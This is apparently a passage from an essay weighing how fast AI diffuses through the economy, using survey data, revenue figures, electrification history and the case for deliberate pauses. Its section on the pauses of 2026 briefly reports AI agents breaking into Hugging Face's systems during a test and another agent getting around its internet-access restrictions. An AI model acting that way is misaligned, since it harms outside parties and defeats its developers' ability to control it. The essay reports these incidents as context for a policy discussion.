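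A superintelligence could presumably have designed the better factory in 1882 and saved much of the trial and error, but that would not have given owners a reason to scrap a working steam plant. Electricity also needed new wires and motors, while AI reaches firms through computers and internet connections they already have. Forty years is therefore a poor forecast for AI, but electrification shows that competing firms can take decades to use an invention well.

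Narayanan and Kapoor are not sure that people now adopt new technologies faster than they used to. In August 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Personal computers took three years to reach 20 per cent. But a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and people used generative AI for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of their working hours.

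### Counting the firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. About 18 per cent said yes in November 2025 and 22 per cent in July 2026. If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach half in March 2031.

However, new technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle. On the simplest such curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows by a constant factor. If p is the share of firms using AI, that ratio is

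p ÷ (1 − p)

The ratio of firms that have adopted to firms that have not rose from 0.22 to 0.28 in eight months, a factor of about 1.28. If it keeps growing by that factor every eight months, it will reach 1 (half of all firms) in late 2029 and 9 (90 per cent) in 2035. Both this forecast and the straight-line one rest on only two rounded figures. If the share of firms rose by three percentage points instead of four, the straight line reaches half in late 2032.

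Short trends in these data have misled people before. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported in November 2025 that the share of Americans working at firms that use AI had fallen by one percentage point to 11 per cent. The bureau then asked only about AI used to produce goods and services, whereas the later figures come from a broader question about any business function. In another survey, the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46 to 37 per cent between June and September 2025. A third survey found that daily use rose only from 12.1 to 12.6 per cent of working-age adults in a year.

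Surveys of small businesses give much higher figures. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) covers one by the US Chamber of Commerce, PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* describes another, and The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a survey of graduates of a Goldman Sachs business programme.

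| Survey | Who answered | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, July 2026 | American businesses of all sizes | use in the past two weeks | 22% |
| US Chamber of Commerce, 2026 | small businesses | any use | 66% |
| PYMNTS | small and medium-sized businesses | at least occasional use | 74% |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | 2,473 graduates of its programme | any use | 86% |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | the same people | AI fully integrated into core operations | 15% |

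The two Goldman Sachs figures come from the same people, so the definition alone can change the answer almost sixfold. These respondents have taken a bank's business course and are probably keener on new methods than most small-business owners. The Census Bureau's sample is more representative, but the bureau counts a bakery with three employees the same as a supermarket chain, so its percentage does not measure how much of the economy uses AI.

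### Users and revenues

By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 1.2 billion in September 2026, doubling every nine or ten months on average. About one person in seven now uses it each week, so the number of users can double fewer than three more times before it includes everyone.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor warned against reading too much into ChatGPT's early growth. It had taken about a year to double from 100 to 200 million users, and they thought it had run out of curious first users. The slowdown was temporary, as the number of users has since grown another sixfold. Their warning against confusing deployment, which gives people access to a capability, with diffusion, which requires people to use it, still applies. In the summer of 2025, almost a year after OpenAI introduced its slower and more capable "thinking" models, less than 1 per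 cent of users chose one on any given day.

Revenue is harder to dismiss, because customers pay only for what they think is useful. OpenAI's annualised revenue, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was about 6 billion dollars in 2024 and over 20 billion in 2025. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that it was near 70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's at over 65 billion at the end of July. If both reports are right, the two companies together take in about 135 billion dollars a year, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the world economy. Mint quotes a JPMorgan Chase estimate that AI services need to earn around 650 billion a year to justify planned spending on data centres up to 2030. A year ago they earned about 50 billion.

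These figures are consistent with the Census Bureau's. A software company that multiplies its spending on AI can add a great deal to Anthropic's revenue without increasing the number of firms that use AI. Revenue can therefore grow tenfold while most of the economy changes little.

### Why use is not yet effect

Even firms that use AI mostly report small effects. In February 2026 the National Bureau of Economic Research published a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The Japanese technology site @IT reports in *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) that about 69 per cent of the firms used some form of AI, but 89 per cent saw no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The average gain in sales per employee was 0.29 per cent. The executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week and expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent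 over the next three years.

AI use is nevertheless spreading in some of these countries. *High hopes*, an investment newsletter's post about the same survey, notes that the share of British firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 per cent in less than a year. But according to @IT, 60 per cent of the firms surveyed also expected AI to have no effect on their productivity in the next three years.

If AI lets a software company write code 2.8 times as fast, and writing code is a little over a third of the work behind a release, then by Amdahl's law the company can bring out releases only about 30 per cent faster. Deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing to ship it still take as long as before. Downloads also depend on how much time users have, which hasn't increased.

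Some small firms do report gains. In the PYMNTS survey, 44 per cent said AI had helped their finances, and 27 per cent had seen no effect. Among frequent users, 68 per cent increased their revenue in 2025, compared with 37 per cent of firms that rarely or never used AI. As PYMNTS says, this does not prove that AI caused the growth. A growing firm has more money and more reason to try new tools.

Flat figures so far are weak evidence about the long run. Measurements of electricity's economic effect in 1900 would have missed the gains that came later, as would measurements of computers' effect in 1987, when the economist Robert Solow joked that computers appeared everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The surveys also mostly describe the AI of 2023 to 2025, so they are evidence that people take time to use an assistant well, but not of how people would treat a system that needs no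 help from them.

### Whether AI could bypass adoption

Defenders of a fast take-off can reply that highly capable AI does not have to wait for old firms to change. It could found its own firms, take over whole jobs so that nobody has to redesign the work around it, or operate where rules are weak. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a blog post, presents both sides. It discusses an analysis in which the trading firm Citadel Securities argues that AI may improve itself, but that this will not make firms adopt it faster. The title refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that progress comes largely from new firms driving out old ones.

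In an April 2026 experiment, described in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues had an AI agent write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent lost track of where it had stored its login details and invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, and one of these errors required a person to step in. Making and submitting the app cost 25 dollars, but the whole experiment cost about 1,000 dollars, mostly because the agent kept checking on the app's progress. The agent needed no programmers or office staff, but the app still had to pass Apple's review, and people still had to download it.

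A company run by AI would face the same problem on a larger scale. It would need customers, suppliers, a bank account and often a licence. Amazon began selling books online in 1995 and had few of the habits that held back older shops, yet thirty years later online sales make up only about 16 per cent of American retail. But OpenAI and Anthropic are also new firms, and their revenues have grown much faster than Amazon's did. New firms can grow very quickly where customers can buy a digital product without anyone's permission.

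AI systems that could take over whole jobs would avoid the slow redesign that slowed the adoption of electricity. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* recalls Narayanan saying in an interview that he would change his view considerably if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special preparation in 2025 or 2026. Claims about what AI agents can do need checking, however. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* that the prompt was thousands of lines long. Google had not published the code, so nobody could tell how much of it the agents had copied.

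Some jobs also require permission. An AI, however capable, cannot do a medical researcher's job by itself unless people let it run large experiments on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor, who give this example, think people should not let it.

In *AI 2027*, the United States and China both create special economic zones where AI systems can build a robot economy without the usual permits, because neither country wants to fall behind. War has shortened such delays before. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, doubling output each year on average. The government was the only customer that mattered, so manufacturers didn't have to wait for millions of people to change their habits.

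Commercial rivalry is a weaker argument for fast adoption. The blog post *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* objects that people dismiss court cases, old computer systems and political resistance by citing "competitive pressures". The history of electricity supports this objection, since factory owners in 1900 also competed fiercely but were slow to electrify. Competition rewards firms for changing quickly, but they still have to work out how to change.

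The bypass reply therefore works for some effects but not for others. A government at war could use AI-designed weapons without waiting for hospitals, schools or small shops to adopt anything. Harmful uses need very few people, whereas an economy in which most people work and live differently needs most people to take part. In a May 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan again argue that the economic effects will be slow, but concede that an attacker does not have to wait for adoption. Slow diffusion thus does not protect a power company against a criminal who uses AI to break in. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that governments strengthen defences in advance, for instance by testing the computer systems of schools and hospitals.

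Narayanan and Kapoor also admit in their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

### The pauses of 2026

Some delays are deliberate. In July 2026, during a test, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September another agent got around the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tools, and by the end of the month it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to The Wall Street Journal. Anthropic had also halted some outside tests and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks.

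Interruptions of this length hardly affect the dates in this debate. A two-week pause would lengthen a three-month round of AI improvement by about a sixth. The real delay was probably shorter, because the companies kept working on other things.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate across borders. He hoped these measures would give society "an extra year or two". Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

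One company gains little by slowing down alone. Anthropic recognised this in February, when it dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate and said it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Coordination would solve this problem, but every leading company would have to take part, probably including those in China.

The American government has refused to impose a slowdown. President Trump said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The United States and China have also agreed to hold talks on AI, but neither the talks nor the accord commits anyone to a slower pace.

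### Time to prepare and time for effects

Critics such as Kelly expect the predicted effects to come late, while Amodei fears that they may come before people are ready. Let P be the date by which governments and companies have the necessary safeguards in place. People are ready in time if

P < H + T

where H is again the date of human-level AI and T the length of the take-off. The predicted benefits arrive in time if H + T + E < D. A pause makes H or T larger, so it helps with the first condition and makes the second harder to meet.

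How much an extra year or two would help depends on what has to be ready. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for the largest AI developers, in June 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Two years would be long enough for a law like that. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, but the European Union postponed the main duties for high-risk systems this summer, and they will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Two extra years would cover less than a third of that time. Slow lawmaking also affects adoption. Companies can do much as they like until strict rules apply, but after that the rules delay the use of AI in hospitals.

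About ten million people die of cancer each year, so if AI is going to cure most cancers, pausing its development for a year could result in millions of deaths. But this depends on what limits how soon patients can be treated. Suppose that a capable enough AI could exist in 2028, but hospitals won't be ready to use its treatments until 2035. Postponing the AI to 2030 would then do patients little harm, provided that hospitals use the time to prepare and the treatments take no more than five years to develop and test. If AI could instead bypass those institutions and cure people by 2031, the same postponement would delay the cures by the full two years. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that adoption is slow should therefore think a pause would do little harm but isn't very urgent, while someone who expects AI to bypass adoption should think a pause would do more harm but is also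 more necessary.
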